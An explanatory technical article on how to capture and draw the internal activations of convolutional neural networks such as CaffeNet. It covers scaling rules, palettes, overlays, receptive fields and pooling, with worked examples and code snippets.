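# Visualising the internal activations of convolutional neural networks during inference

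## What a convolutional network computes on one image

Visualising the activations of a convolutional neural network means drawing pictures of the numbers the network computes while turning an image into an answer. A convolutional network is a machine-learning model, applied mostly to images, that passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer turns one block of numbers into another, and every number a layer outputs is an activation. In a classifier, the last block holds one probability for each class, such as "tabby cat" or "computer keyboard". Most earlier blocks keep the two-dimensional layout of the photograph, so software can show them as small grey images in which bright areas mark strong responses. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, released a tool that draws every layer live from a webcam. They report that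 watching the activations change as people and objects move in front of the camera builds useful intuitions about how these networks work.

These pictures come from inference, when training is over and the network runs once on one image with its weights fixed. This run is called a forward pass.

Since about 2021, transformers have replaced convolutional networks in many vision tasks. A transformer cuts an image into patches and lets every patch interact with every other, and the computation this takes grows with the square of the number of patches. *A Hardware-Aware Comprehensive Study of Edge Vision Deployment* (Le, Le and Vo, 2026) reports that small convolutional networks still dominate on low-power microcontrollers. Convolutional networks also still led the main benchmarks for outlining organs and tumours in 3D medical scans when *Primus* (Wald, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presented a transformer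 that matched the best of them.

### A filter slides over the image

A greyscale photograph is stored as a grid of brightness values. A filter is a much smaller grid of weights learned in training. A convolutional layer places the filter over the top-left corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds the products to get a dot product. It then adds a learned number called the bias and stores the total. The layer moves the filter a step to the right and repeats the calculation, continuing across every row.

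Take a 5×5 image that is dark on the left (brightness 1) and bright on the right (brightness 5), a 3×3 filter with −1 down its left column and 1 down its right, and a bias of −2:

```
image         filter      totals       after ReLU
1 1 1 5 5     -1 0 1      -2 10 10     0 10 10
1 1 1 5 5     -1 0 1      -2 10 10     0 10 10
1 1 1 5 5     -1 0 1      -2 10 10     0 10 10
1 1 1 5 5
1 1 1 5 5
```

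When the window covers the three dark columns, the contributions from the left and right weights cancel, leaving only the bias. When the window moves one step to the right, it straddles the edge. Each row gives (−1 × 1) + (0 × 1) + (1 × 5) = 4, so the three rows give 12, and the bias of −2 reduces the total to 10. The grid of totals is a feature map, and each position in it is a unit. In greyscale, this map would be dark in its left column and bright in the other two, so a viewer could see roughly where the edge lies.

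The last column of the example applies ReLU, the function max(0, x), which sets every negative total to zero. Without a nonlinear function such as this between layers, a stack of convolutions would be equivalent to a single linear operation, and the extra layers would add nothing. ReLU also discards the differences between negative totals. If the image ran from bright to dark instead, the same filter would give −12 − 2 = −14 at the edge. ReLU would set both this strong mismatch and the flat patch at −2 to 0, so they would look equally black on the screen.

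A colour image is three grids (red, green and blue), so a filter for it has three slices, and the layer adds the products from all three into one total. A layer also has many filters. Each produces its own feature map, and these parallel outputs are the layer's channels. Filters in the next layer need a slice for every incoming channel they read, just as the first layer's filters need one for each colour. Written out for filter *k* at row *i* and column *j*, counting from zero, a convolution followed by ReLU is:

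a(k, i, j) = max(0, b(k) + Σ w(k, c, u, v) · x(c, s·i + u, s·j + v))

Here x is the layer's input, c runs over the incoming channels, and u and v run over the filter's rows and columns. The stride s is the number of positions the filter moves at each step. The formula omits the border of zeros that many layers first add around the input so that the filter can reach the edges. The weights w and the bias b do not depend on i or j, so a filter applies the same computation everywhere in the image, and its feature map records the result at each position.

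### CaffeNet, layer by layer

AlexNet can serve as an example of the sizes involved in a real network. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) introduced it, and it won that year's ImageNet competition in sorting photographs into 1,000 classes. Its top-five error was about 16%, against 26% for the runner-up. Caffe, an open-source deep-learning framework from the Berkeley AI research group BAIR, comes with a close copy called CaffeNet, which BAIR describes as AlexNet "with a minor variation".

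The readme from BVLC, the Berkeley centre that released the model, lists two differences between CaffeNet and AlexNet. CaffeNet pools before it normalises, where AlexNet does the reverse, and it was trained without varying the lighting of the training photographs. The readme gives CaffeNet's accuracy as 57.4% for its first guess and 80.4% for its first five. Much better classifiers have existed for years, but CaffeNet is still a useful example here because it is small and has a single path from input to output. Yosinski and colleagues also visualised a nearly identical network, with pooling and normalisation in the same order as CaffeNet.

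The input is a 227×227 colour image, and the software first subtracts the average colour of the ImageNet photographs from it. Caffe's example notebook prints the shape of every layer's output. The filter and window sizes below come from a specification, hosted by MIT CSAIL, for a version of CaffeNet that recognises scenes. The counts in the last column are the products of each shape's dimensions.

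| Layer | Operation | Output (channels × height × width) | Numbers held |
|---|---|---|---|
| data | colour image, mean subtracted | 3 × 227 × 227 | 154,587 |
| conv1 | 96 filters of 11×11, stride 4 | 96 × 55 × 55 | 290,400 |
| pool1 | maximum over 3×3 windows, stride 2 | 96 × 27 × 27 | 69,984 |
| norm1 | normalisation | 96 × 27 × 27 | 69,984 |
| conv2 | 256 filters of 5×5 | 256 × 27 × 27 | 186,624 |
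| pool2 | maximum over 3×3 windows, stride 2 | 256 × 13 × 13 | 43,264 |
| norm2 | normalisation | 256 × 13 × 13 | 43,264 |
| conv3 | 384 filters of 3×3 | 384 × 13 × 13 | 64,896 |
| conv4 | 384 filters of 3×3 | 384 × 13 × 13 | 64,896 |
| conv5 | 256 filters of 3×3 | 256 × 13 × 13 | 43,264 |
| pool5 | maximum over 3×3 windows, stride 2 | 256 × 6 × 6 | 9,216 |
| fc6 | fully connected | 4,096 | 4,096 |
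| fc7 | fully connected | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| fc8 | fully connected, one score per class | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| prob | softmax | 1,000 | 1,000 |

ReLU has no row of its own because Caffe overwrites the output of each convolutional layer, and of fc6 and fc7, with the rectified values. The values labelled "conv1" therefore include no negative numbers.

In conv1, an 11-pixel window that moves 4 pixels at a time (its stride) fits across a 227-pixel image at (227 − 11)/4 + 1 = 55 positions, so each map is 55×55. Pooling layers shrink each map by keeping only the largest value in each small window. Normalisation layers keep the maps the same size but reduce each activation when nearby channels are also active at the same position. By conv5, the maps have shrunk to 13×13, forming a coarse grid over the photograph, and the number of channels has grown from 96 to 256.

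From conv1 to pool5, the network produces 2,336 feature maps for one photograph. All its layers after the input together hold just under 900,000 numbers, nearly a third of them in conv1. The weights are distributed very differently. Conv1 has only 34,848 filter weights (96 × 3 × 11 × 11), because each filter is applied at all 3,025 positions of its map. Layer fc6 outputs only 4,096 numbers but has 37.7 million weights, well over half of the roughly 60 million parameters that Yosinski and colleagues give for AlexNet. The layers that produce feature maps therefore contain only a small part of what the network learned in training, at least by parameter count.

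### From feature maps to class scores

Layer fc6 takes the 9,216 numbers of pool5 as one list. The layer is fully connected, meaning that each of its 4,096 units has a separate weight for every number on that list. Each unit computes the dot product of its weights and the list, adds a bias and applies ReLU. Layer fc7 does the same with the output of fc6. Layer fc8 does the same with the output of fc7, but without ReLU, and produces 1,000 scores, one per class.

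Scores can be any size and any sign. Softmax converts them to probabilities by taking the exponential of each score z and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials:

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j))

The results are all positive and add up to 1. They depend only on the differences between scores, so adding the same amount to every score does not change them.

On the cat photograph in the Caffe notebook, the network assigns 31% to "tabby cat", 24% to "tiger cat", 12% to "Egyptian cat", 10% to "red fox" and 7% to "lynx". The other 995 classes share the remaining 15%. The fc8 scores of the top two classes differ by only about 0.27, a narrow lead that the final label "tabby cat" doesn't show.

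### Why some layers can be drawn and others cannot

A convolutional layer's output can be displayed as pictures because the filter moves over the image in order. The top-left unit of a conv1 map gets its value from the top-left corner of the photograph, and the unit to its right gets its value from a window 4 pixels further right. Pooling, normalisation and later convolutions keep this arrangement, so if a cat is on the left of the photograph, a conv5 channel that responds to cat faces has high values on the left of its 13×13 map. Yosinski and colleagues therefore draw conv5 as 256 separate grey images of 13×13 pixels.

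In the fully connected layers, a unit's position no longer corresponds to a location in the image. A programmer could display the 4,096 activations of fc6 as a 64×64 square, but the arrangement of the pixels would mean nothing. Swapping two units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, would swap two pixels in the square but leave the network's output probabilities unchanged. The same is true of any reordering of the units, so their stored order is arbitrary. The Caffe notebook therefore plots fc6 as a line graph and a histogram, which show how many units are active and how strongly.

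The order of conv5's 256 channels is also arbitrary, so a map's place in a mosaic of all 256 has no meaning. Only the layout inside each map comes from the photograph. The output layer is a partial exception because its 1,000 units follow the order of the ImageNet label list, which puts related classes near one another. A line graph for the cat photograph therefore shows a cluster of peaks. This order reflects the meaning of the labels and is unrelated to positions in the image.

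### Four kinds of picture that people confuse

In articles and tutorials, "visualising a convolutional network" can mean at least four different things. All of them can produce a grid of small images or a coloured overlay, but they are used to answer different questions.

Pictures of the weights show the filters themselves, so they need no input image and stay the same whatever the network is processing. Each conv1 filter has three slices, one per colour, and can be displayed as a tiny colour image. Most look like edges at various angles or blobs of colour. Deeper filters are harder to display. A conv2 filter has 48 slices, because it reads only half of the 96 incoming channels, and that is too many to show as a single colour image. An earlier Caffe notebook draws each slice as a separate grey square of 5×5 pixels, so showing the first 48 filters, fewer than a fifth of the layer, takes 2,304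 squares.

Pictures of the activations show what the network's filters produced on one image. They require only a forward pass, and they change whenever the image does. A bright spot means that a filter gave a high value there, but not necessarily that the spot supported the predicted class, because later layers may give that channel little weight or count it against the class.

Class activation mapping shows which parts of the photograph influence the score for a chosen class. It weights each feature map of a late layer by how much that map counts for the class, adds the weighted maps into a single heatmap, and stretches the heatmap over the photograph. In the original method, the weights come from a final layer that works on the average of each map. CaffeNet has no such layer, but a later variant, Grad-CAM, gets its weights from the gradient of the class score (how fast the score changes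 as the activations change) and can use conv5. For the cat photograph, "tabby cat" and "red fox" would generally give different heatmaps, although both are computed from the same 256 feature maps.

Feature visualisation produces an artificial image. The software chooses a channel or a unit, starts from an initial picture, often random noise, and computes how each pixel would have to change to raise the activation. It adjusts the pixels slightly in that direction and repeats the step many times. Without further constraints, this produces extreme pixel values and fine repetitive patterns unlike those in natural photographs, so Yosinski and colleagues apply operations such as blurring between steps to make the picture more recognisable. The ears and fur that appear in the result come from this process rather than from a photograph of a cat. Starting from a different picture can produce a different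 image that also excites the channel.

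## Reading out the activations and drawing them as pictures

A classifier normally returns only its final probabilities. Every feature map is held in memory during the forward pass, but the software may reuse that memory once later layers have finished with the map. Drawing a map therefore requires capturing its values first, and each framework has its own way of doing this.

### Getting the numbers out

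Caffe makes activations easy to read out because it keeps each layer's output in a named array, called a blob, after the forward pass. In the Caffe notebook, `net.blobs['conv5'].data` returns the output of conv5 as a 10 × 256 × 13 × 13 array. The first dimension is 10 because the notebook runs the network on ten overlapping crops of the cat photograph at once. The central crop has index 4, counting from zero, so `data[4]` holds the 256 maps that match the displayed photograph. `data[0]` holds the maps for a corner crop, which would look normal but would not line up with the photograph.

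In Keras, another Python library for neural networks, the programmer instead defines a second model with more outputs. The notebook for the first edition of François Chollet's textbook *Deep Learning with Python* does this with a small network that tells cats from dogs. The second model uses the same trained layers and takes the same 150×150 photograph, but has eight outputs, one for each of the first eight layers (four convolutions, each followed by pooling). One call to `predict` returns eight arrays, which together hold 704 feature maps. The channels come last in these arrays, so the first has the shape 1 × 148 × 148 × 32. In Caffe's order it would be 1 × 32 × 148 × 148, and code written for one order will take meaningless slices from arrays in the other.

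PyTorch builds networks from components called modules, and a programmer can attach a function, called a forward hook, to any of them. According to the reference page for PyTorch's *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook*, which attaches one hook to all modules at once, the hook runs every time a module has computed an output. If the hook returns a value, that value replaces the module's output. A hook intended only for observation should therefore return nothing. This one saves the output of the first convolution in PyTorch's version of AlexNet:

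```
saved = {}

def keep(module, input, output):
    saved["conv1"] = output.detach().clone()

model.features[0].register_forward_hook(keep)
model.eval()
model(photo)
```

Forward hooks capture only the outputs of modules. Taylor and Kriegeskorte (2023), in *Extracting and visualizing hidden activations and computational graphs of PyTorch models*, point out that a programmer can write a ReLU either as a module or as a plain function call. The network computes the same thing either way, but a hook can capture the ReLU's output only if the ReLU is a module. Simple operations such as adding two arrays usually have no module.

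The TorchLens package temporarily replaces every PyTorch function that returns an array with a version that also records its inputs and outputs. It runs the network once and then restores the original functions. The user gets the result of every operation without editing the network's code. Saving every result can take a lot of memory in a large network, so the package also lets the user save only selected layers.

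### Right shape, wrong numbers

An array can have the expected dimensions and still hold the wrong values, which Taylor and Kriegeskorte call a "silent error". Such errors are especially troublesome in visualisation because the resulting picture usually looks plausible.

The most common case of overwriting is CaffeNet's "conv1", which holds rectified values because ReLU replaces the convolution's outputs in place. According to Caffe's layer documentation, this saves memory. To see the original values, a programmer has to give the ReLU layer its own output array and make pool1 read from it. If pool1 still read from "conv1", the rest of the network would receive unrectified values and its output would change.

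The same problem is harder to notice in PyTorch. A hook on a convolution runs before the ReLU, so it receives the original totals. But if the hook stores `output` itself, it stores only a reference to memory, which an in-place ReLU then overwrites. The call to `clone()` in the code above prevents this by making a separate copy. If the stored values contain no negative numbers, they were probably overwritten, since the raw output of a convolution almost always contains some.

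TorchLens includes a more thorough test, which reruns each operation on its saved inputs and compares the result with the saved output. Taylor and Kriegeskorte ran this test on every image and video model in TorchVision, PyTorch's own collection, and on more than 700 models from another collection, TIMM. The test catches errors in the recording but not mistakes in how the run was set up.

One such mistake is to leave the network in training mode. A copy of the 1,000-class CaffeNet file, posted on GitHub by the user yrevar, contains two dropout layers, which in training set a random half of the activations of fc6 and fc7 to zero. These layers work in place, overwriting the stored activations, so a graph of "fc6" would have random gaps that change from run to run, even with the same photograph and weights. CaffeNet's feature maps come before the dropout and would not change. Networks with batch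 normalisation are affected more, because in training mode it rescales each activation using statistics from all the images in the current batch. The feature maps for a photograph of a cat would then depend on the other photographs in the batch. The Caffe notebook switches to inference with `set_phase_test()`, and PyTorch uses `eval()`.

Preprocessing matters just as much. CaffeNet takes pixel values from 0 to 255, in the order blue, green, red, while Chollet's network takes values from 0 to 1. If a programmer gave CaffeNet a photograph scaled from 0 to 1, subtracting the ImageNet average, which is over 100, would leave it almost indistinguishable from a black square. The network would still produce 2,336 maps, and display scaling could give them strong contrast, so the pictures might not reveal the mistake.

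Reading a single layer's output can also miss information if the network has branches. Yosinski and colleagues note that their network has a single path from input to output, so all the information used for the classification must pass through every layer. Many later networks have branches. In each block of a residual network (ResNet), the input takes two routes, one through a few convolutions and one that skips them, and the block adds the results. The output of the last convolution in a block therefore leaves out the information from the skip route. Capturing everything that reaches the next block requires reading the sum. The addition often has no module of its own, so the simplest way to do this is to attach the hook to the whole block.

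Drawing code can overwrite the data it displays. The notebook's drawing function, `vis_square`, starts with the line `data -= data.min()`, which changes the array it receives, and that array shares memory with the network. Drawing conv1 therefore replaces the activations of the drawn maps with brightness values. The notebook also draws the filters with this function, which overwrites the network's weights. The notebook's own pictures are unaffected because it runs the network only once, before drawing anything, but a user who then classified a second photograph would be using the overwritten weights. Computing the brightness in a new array avoids the problem.

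### From 256 arrays to one mosaic

A 13×13 map is tiny, so most tools draw all the maps of a layer side by side. Yosinski and colleagues place the 256 maps of conv5 in a 16×16 grid, filled row by row in the network's channel order. The software can build this grid without drawing each map separately. It reshapes the 256 × 13 × 13 array to 16 × 16 × 13 × 13, swaps the middle two dimensions, and reshapes the result into a 208×208 image. The swap keeps the rows of each map together in their own square of the grid.

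If channels, rows and columns are all numbered from zero, channel *k* is in row ⌊k/16⌋ and column k mod 16. Yosinski and colleagues describe a conv5 channel, number 151, that responds to human and animal faces. Since 151 = 9 × 16 + 7, its tile is in the tenth row and eighth column if their numbering starts at zero, and one tile further left if it starts at one. It is easy to confuse the two conventions, as Chollet does in his notebook when he refers to the "3rd channel" of the first layer but draws index 3, which is the fourth.

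A layer's channels do not always fill a square grid. Conv1 has 96 maps of 55×55 pixels, so its 10×10 grid measures 550×550 pixels and has four spare tiles. Conv3 and conv4 have 384 maps each, which leaves 16 spare tiles in a 20×20 grid. `vis_square` fills the spare tiles with a constant shade, which the notebook sets to white for some layers and mid-grey for others. A viewer could mistake these tiles for maps without any structure. Chollet's code instead draws only complete rows of 16 maps, so it would omit the last eight maps of a 40-channel layer without warning. This doesn't happen in his network because each layer has 32, 64 or 128 channels.

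A large mosaic can also have more activations than the picture has pixels, so small bright spots can disappear. The first layer of Chollet's network makes a mosaic 2,368 activations wide, which his code draws 16 inches wide. At 72 pixels per inch, that is at most 1,152 pixels, fewer than one for every two activations. When small maps are enlarged, plotting software may smooth them, which adds gradual transitions that are not in the activations. The Caffe notebook turns smoothing off so that every activation appears as a plain square.

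### Turning activations into brightness

Activations have no natural upper limit, but a greyscale pixel runs from 0 (black) to 255 (white), so a display scaling rule converts activations to pixel values. The choice of rule can change a mosaic more than changing the photograph does.

`vis_square` finds the smallest value *m* and the largest value *M* among all the maps it draws together, and stretches everything between them:

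brightness = 255 · (a − m) / (M − m)

Chollet's code treats each map separately. It subtracts the map's mean μ, divides by its standard deviation σ (a measure of how widely the values spread around the mean), multiplies by 64 and adds 128. It then clips the result, so that anything below 0 becomes 0 and anything above 255 becomes 255:

brightness = clip(128 + 64 · (a − μ) / σ, 0, 255)

Suppose map A holds the activations 0, 2, 4 and 10, and map B is map A divided by 200, so it holds 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05. Under the shared range, m is 0 and M is 10. Map A gets the brightness values 0, 51, 102 and 255, but the strongest activation in map B gets only 1, so map B looks black on a screen.

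Under Chollet's rule, map A has a mean of 4. The squared distances from the mean are 16, 4, 0 and 36, which average 14, so the standard deviation is √14, or about 3.74. The activation 10 lies 6 above the mean, so it becomes 128 + 64 × 6 / 3.74, or about 231. The other three activations become about 60, 94 and 128. Map B's activations, mean and standard deviation are all 200 times smaller, so the factor of 200 cancels and the two maps have the same four values and look identical.

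Many tools scale each map by its own minimum and maximum. A plotting library does this by default when it draws one map at a time. The notebook *visualizing activations of mobilenet with tensorflow js* applies one minimum and maximum to the entire layer when its `channelNormalize` option is off.

| Rule | Map A (0, 2, 4, 10) | Map B (0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.05) | A map of zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| One range for all maps (`vis_square`) | 0, 51, 102, 255 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | black |
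| Own range for each map | 0, 51, 102, 255 | 0, 51, 102, 255 | 0 ÷ 0 |
| Own mean and deviation (Chollet) | 60, 94, 128, 231 | 60, 94, 128, 231 | 0 ÷ 0 |

Scaling all channels to a shared range lets the viewer compare them, since equal brightness means equal activation, but one very strong channel can make most of the others look dark. Scaling each map separately reveals the pattern inside it but removes all information about its strength, so a channel that barely responded can look as bright as the strongest one in the layer.

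Under Chollet's rule, the shade of zero also varies from map to map. In map A, zero gets a brightness of 60. In a 13×13 map with one active unit and 168 zeros, the zeros get a brightness of about 123 and the active unit is pure white, whatever its activation. Two tiles with the same grey background may therefore have quite different activations there. The clipping also turns everything more than about two standard deviations above the mean the same white, so the reader cannot distinguish the highest peaks in a map.

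Drawing the maps on a shared range still does not show which channels matter most. Map B's activations could be 200 times smaller than map A's, but if the weights applied to them are 200 times larger, map B could matter just as much to the result.

### What a blank tile means

After ReLU, some maps contain only zeros. Chollet's rule then divides zero by zero, which gives "not a number". The copy of the notebook from *Deep Learning with Python* shows the resulting warning about an invalid value in a division. The code then converts this value to a whole number between 0 and 255. The result depends on the machine but is usually 0, which gives the tile the darkest colour in the palette.

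According to the notebook, more and more tiles are blank in the deeper layers because the pattern encoded by the filter "isn't found in the input image". Under Chollet's rule, a blank tile is strong evidence that the channel was inactive, because even a very weak response would have been stretched to full contrast. A mosaic drawn with `vis_square` uses the shared range, so a black tile could be either a map of zeros or map B, and the notebook's interpretation would not be safe.

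Even a map of true zeros supports a narrower conclusion than the one in the notebook, because ReLU also outputs zero for near matches whose values fall just below zero. Some channels also stay at zero for every image, which can only be detected by running other photographs through the network. Chollet's rule is also ambiguous because a map with the same positive value everywhere has a standard deviation of zero, so a channel that responded equally across the entire image could give the same blank tile as one that didn't respond at all.

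Programmers often avoid the division by zero by adding a tiny number to the divisor. InFoCusp's *tf_cnnvis*, a visualisation library for TensorFlow networks, stretches images from their minimum to their maximum and has an `epsilon` parameter of 0.0000001, presumably for this purpose. Chollet's notebook adds a tiny number when it prepares its feature visualisations, but not when it draws activations. If it did so for activations, a map of zeros would become a uniform mid-tone of 128. An inactive channel can therefore appear as a black or grey tile depending on a detail of the code that captions don't mention.

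### When the scale moves

Most simple programs recalculate the brightness scale for every frame of a video. Suppose the strongest activation in a layer is 10, and a unit with an activation of 4 has a brightness of 102. Someone then holds up an object that drives a different channel to 40. The unit's activation is still 4, but its brightness drops to about 26. Most of the mosaic also goes dark, and a viewer could easily conclude that the new object had suppressed the other channels.

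Scaling each map separately hides real changes in activation strength instead. If map A faded smoothly into map B, the tile would look the same throughout, even though the activations had fallen by a factor of 200. A channel that responds to faces might have only faint, noisy activations after the person leaves. Separate scaling would stretch that noise to full contrast, so the tile would flicker as though the channel were strongly active.

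Fixing the scale in advance solves this problem. A programmer can run a few hundred images through the network, record the highest activation of each layer or channel, and use those limits for every frame. Unusually strong responses will be clipped to white, but any change in brightness will come from a change in activation. The mosaics of two still photographs also need the same limits before a viewer can compare them. Printing the limits beside the picture helps too, though few published mosaics include them.

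### Negative values and colour

Maps after ReLU have no negative values, so a palette from dark to light suits them well. Convolution outputs before ReLU can be negative, as can the class scores in fc8. If a greyscale is stretched from the minimum to the maximum of such values, the shade for zero depends on the image. In a map that runs from −14 to 10, zero is a light grey, at level 149 of 255. If another image lowers the minimum to −30 and the maximum stays at 10, zero moves to 191. The viewer therefore cannot tell which units are positive, and so which ones the ReLU will leave unchanged.

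A diverging palette distinguishes negative activations from positive ones. It uses a neutral colour such as white for zero, one hue for negative values and another for positive ones, with each hue growing stronger further from zero. The browser tool CNN Explainer uses such a palette. The range must be symmetrical around zero to keep zero white. If the activations run from −14 to 10, the palette should run from −14 to 14, the largest absolute value in each direction. Then −14 is full blue, −2 is faint blue and 10 is a fairly strong red. If the software stretches the palette from −14 to 10 instead, white falls on −2, and a unit at zero looks slightly positive.

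Colour can also mislead when there are no negative values. The Caffe-style notebook *Classification with Inception-V3* uses greyscale by default and includes a comment describing a colour heatmap as "potentially misleading". The problem usually comes from a rainbow palette, which runs from blue through green and yellow to red. Its lightness rises and falls, and some of its hues change abruptly, so a smooth slope in the activations appears to have bands and edges. Chollet draws his mosaics with viridis, a palette that gets steadily lighter from dark purple to yellow.

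### Laying a map over the photograph

Software can enlarge the map to the size of the photograph and blend the two to show which part of the photograph a bright area corresponds to. Chollet's notebook does this with a Grad-CAM heatmap for a photograph of elephants, and the procedure is the same for a single feature map. The code stretches the heatmap to the dimensions of the photograph, converts it to colours, multiplies these by 0.4 and adds them to the photograph. Its rainbow palette starts at dark blue, so even areas with a value of zero get a blue tint. Making the overlay more transparent where the activation is lower would leave these areas unchanged.

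Enlarging a map adds no information. Conv5 has 13 cells across a 227-pixel image, so each cell becomes a square about 17.5 pixels wide. Most software interpolates instead of drawing squares, filling the pixels between cell centres with intermediate values, so a single active cell surrounded by zeros becomes a soft, rounded blob. The blob is the same whether the cell responded to an eye, a wheel or a letter, even though it looks as if it follows the object's shape.

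Thresholding turns the blob into a region with a definite border. The software picks a cut-off and keeps only the pixels above it. Suppose the active cell has a value of 10 and its neighbours are at zero. With linear interpolation, the value falls from 10 to 0 over 17.5 pixels on each side. A cut-off of 5 gives a region 17.5 pixels across, a cut-off of 2 gives 28 pixels, and a cut-off of 8 gives 7. Only the cut-off changes the region's width in this example, so the border doesn't measure the object's size.

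A cut-off at half of a map's own maximum marks some region in every photograph where the channel is even weakly active. Network Dissection, a method for testing channels against labelled images, avoids this problem by setting each channel's threshold from its activations over an entire dataset.

### How much of the photograph a cell depends on

A cell in conv5 represents a square 17.5 pixels wide in the overlay, but its activation depends on a much larger part of the photograph, called its receptive field. This mismatch is a bigger problem than the soft edges of a blob. The size of the receptive field depends only on the filter sizes and strides.

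Two numbers are enough to keep track of it. Let r be the width in pixels of the region that can influence one unit, and let j be the distance in pixels between the regions of two neighbouring units, which is called the step. For the image itself both are 1. A unit in the next layer reads k neighbouring positions of the layer before. The first of these covers r_prev pixels, and each of the other k − 1 positions extends the region by j_prev pixels. Moving to the next unit shifts the window by s positions, where s is the stride. So:

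r = r_prev + (k − 1) · j_prev

j = j_prev · s

For CaffeNet this gives:

| Layer | Window k | Stride s | Receptive field r | Step j |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| image | | | 1 | 1 |
| conv1 | 11 | 4 | 1 + 10 × 1 = 11 | 4 |
| pool1 | 3 | 2 | 11 + 2 × 4 = 19 | 8 |
| conv2 | 5 | 1 | 19 + 4 × 8 = 51 | 8 |
| pool2 | 3 | 2 | 51 + 2 × 8 = 67 | 16 |
| conv3 | 3 | 1 | 67 + 2 × 16 = 99 | 16 |
| conv4 | 3 | 1 | 99 + 2 × 16 = 131 | 16 |
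| conv5 | 3 | 1 | 131 + 2 × 16 = 163 | 16 |

The table omits ReLU and the two normalisation layers because they do not combine neighbouring positions. A cell in conv5 depends on a region 163 pixels wide, in an image 227 pixels wide, and the next cell depends on a region 16 pixels further along, so the two regions share 147 of their 163 columns. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Araujo, Norris and Sim, 2019) derives an equivalent formula and reports a width of 195 pixels and a step of 32 for a version of AlexNet. Adding CaffeNet's last pooling layer to the table gives the same numbers, since 163 + 2 × 16 = 195.

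Their article also shows how to find the centre of each region. In conv5 the centres lie at pixels 17, 33, 49 and so on up to 209, counting from zero. An overlay that stretches the map to the edges of the photograph places the first cell's centre near pixel 8 and the last near pixel 218. The middle cell is in the right place, but cells at the border are about 9 pixels too far out. This hardly matters for a rough look, but it does for comparing the map with the exact position of an object.

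The receptive fields of cells at the edges also extend beyond the photograph. The first cell's would run from pixel −64 to pixel 98, so part of its input comes from the borders of zeros that CaffeNet adds in conv2 and later layers. Only the 25 cells in the central 5×5 block of conv5 have receptive fields entirely inside the image. A row of bright cells along the edge of a map can therefore be a response to the zeros, so it is worth checking whether the row remains when the photograph changes.

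In deeper networks, the calculated receptive field is often too large to show which part of the image a cell responds to. Araujo, Norris and Sim give a receptive field of 483 pixels for ResNet-50 and 3,039 for Inception-ResNet-v2, both far wider than the images these networks usually process. If a network has several routes from input to output, each route has its own receptive field, and the largest is used as the network's. On this measure, every cell in the last maps of such a network could respond to anything in the photograph, so an overlay would be pointless.

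Overlays work in practice because the pixels in a receptive field do not all have the same influence. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) measure a pixel's influence by how much a unit's activation changes when that pixel changes slightly. They distinguish the theoretical receptive field, which contains every pixel that could have any influence, from the effective receptive field, which contains only those with non-negligible influence.

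The difference comes from the number of routes by which a pixel can reach the unit. In a one-dimensional image passed through three layers, each with a filter of three equal weights and a stride of 1, the unit's receptive field is seven pixels wide. From left to right, these pixels have 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1 routes to the unit. In two dimensions the counts multiply, so a corner pixel has 1/49 of the influence of the central one.

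As the number of layers n grows, this profile approaches a Gaussian bell curve. The width of the curve grows in proportion to √n, while the width of the theoretical field grows in proportion to n, so the effective field takes up a shrinking fraction of the theoretical field. The proof covers simplified networks, with no nonlinear functions or with convenient assumptions about them, so Luo and colleagues also measured real ones. In a residual network that labels every part of a street scene, the last convolutional layer had a theoretical receptive field of 505×505 pixels. The effective field was about 100 pixels in diameter before training and about 150 afterwards, when it covered roughly 7% of the theoretical area.

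They give no figure for CaffeNet, but their reasoning allows a rough estimate. If all weights were equal and the pooling layers took averages, the influence on a conv5 cell would have a standard deviation of about 27 pixels, so two standard deviations on either side of the centre would cover about 106 of the 163 pixels. The real figure depends on the trained weights. It also varies with the photograph, because a ReLU that outputs zero blocks every route through it, and max pooling passes on only the largest value in each window.

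A bright cell in conv5 is best read as a response to something in a region around the cell's centre, probably about 100 pixels wide. The middle of that region affects the response most. If the channel responds to cat faces, the brightest cell is probably on the face, but the bright area may well extend into the background or miss an ear. Covering part of the photograph with a grey patch and running the network again can narrow down the location further by showing whether the activation depended on the covered part.

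## How pooling and normalisation layers are displayed

CaffeNet has five pooling and normalisation layers before fc6: pool1, norm1, pool2, norm2 and pool5. They apply fixed rules to the maps they receive, so they have no filters or weights to draw. Their outputs are still stacks of feature maps, which the tool by Yosinski and colleagues shows the same way as convolutional outputs.

Flipping between the grids before and after a pooling or normalisation layer is the easiest way to see what the layer does. Both kinds of layer keep the channels in order, so tile 40 of pool1 is a smaller version of tile 40 of conv1, and tile 40 of norm1 is a rescaled version of tile 40 of pool1. Tiles before and after a convolutional layer don't match up this way, because each output map combines many input maps.

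### Max pooling

CaffeNet's pooling layers keep the largest activation in each 3×3 window and move the window two positions at a time, which shrinks a 55×55 map from conv1 to 27×27 in pool1. CNN Explainer animates max pooling by sliding a window across a map.

Since the window is three positions wide and moves by two, neighbouring windows overlap by one row or column. The effect of this overlap is visible in a 5×5 map with a single activation of 8:

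```
before        after       before        after
0 0 0 0 0     8 8         0 0 0 0 0     8 0
0 0 0 0 0     8 8         0 8 0 0 0     0 0
0 0 8 0 0                 0 0 0 0 0
0 0 0 0 0                 0 0 0 0 0
0 0 0 0 0                 0 0 0 0 0
```

On the left, the 8 is in the centre, where all four windows overlap, so all four output cells become 8. On the right, the 8 is one cell further up and to the left, where only the first window contains it, so only one output cell becomes 8. If the 8 had moved only one cell to the left, two windows would have contained it. An isolated bright unit in the interior of a larger map likewise produces one, two or four bright cells, depending on its position.

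Bright areas tend to take up more of the tile after max pooling, because each output cell takes the highest value in its window. If a tenth of the units in a map were active and scattered at random, a 3×3 window would contain no active units with probability 0.9⁹, or about 39%, so about 61% of the cells would be active after pooling. The increase is smaller in real maps, where active units usually form clusters. Dark gaps shrink. A dark line one or two units wide in a bright area always disappears, because every window that touches it also contains a bright unit. A line three units wide leaves a trace only if it lines up with the windows.

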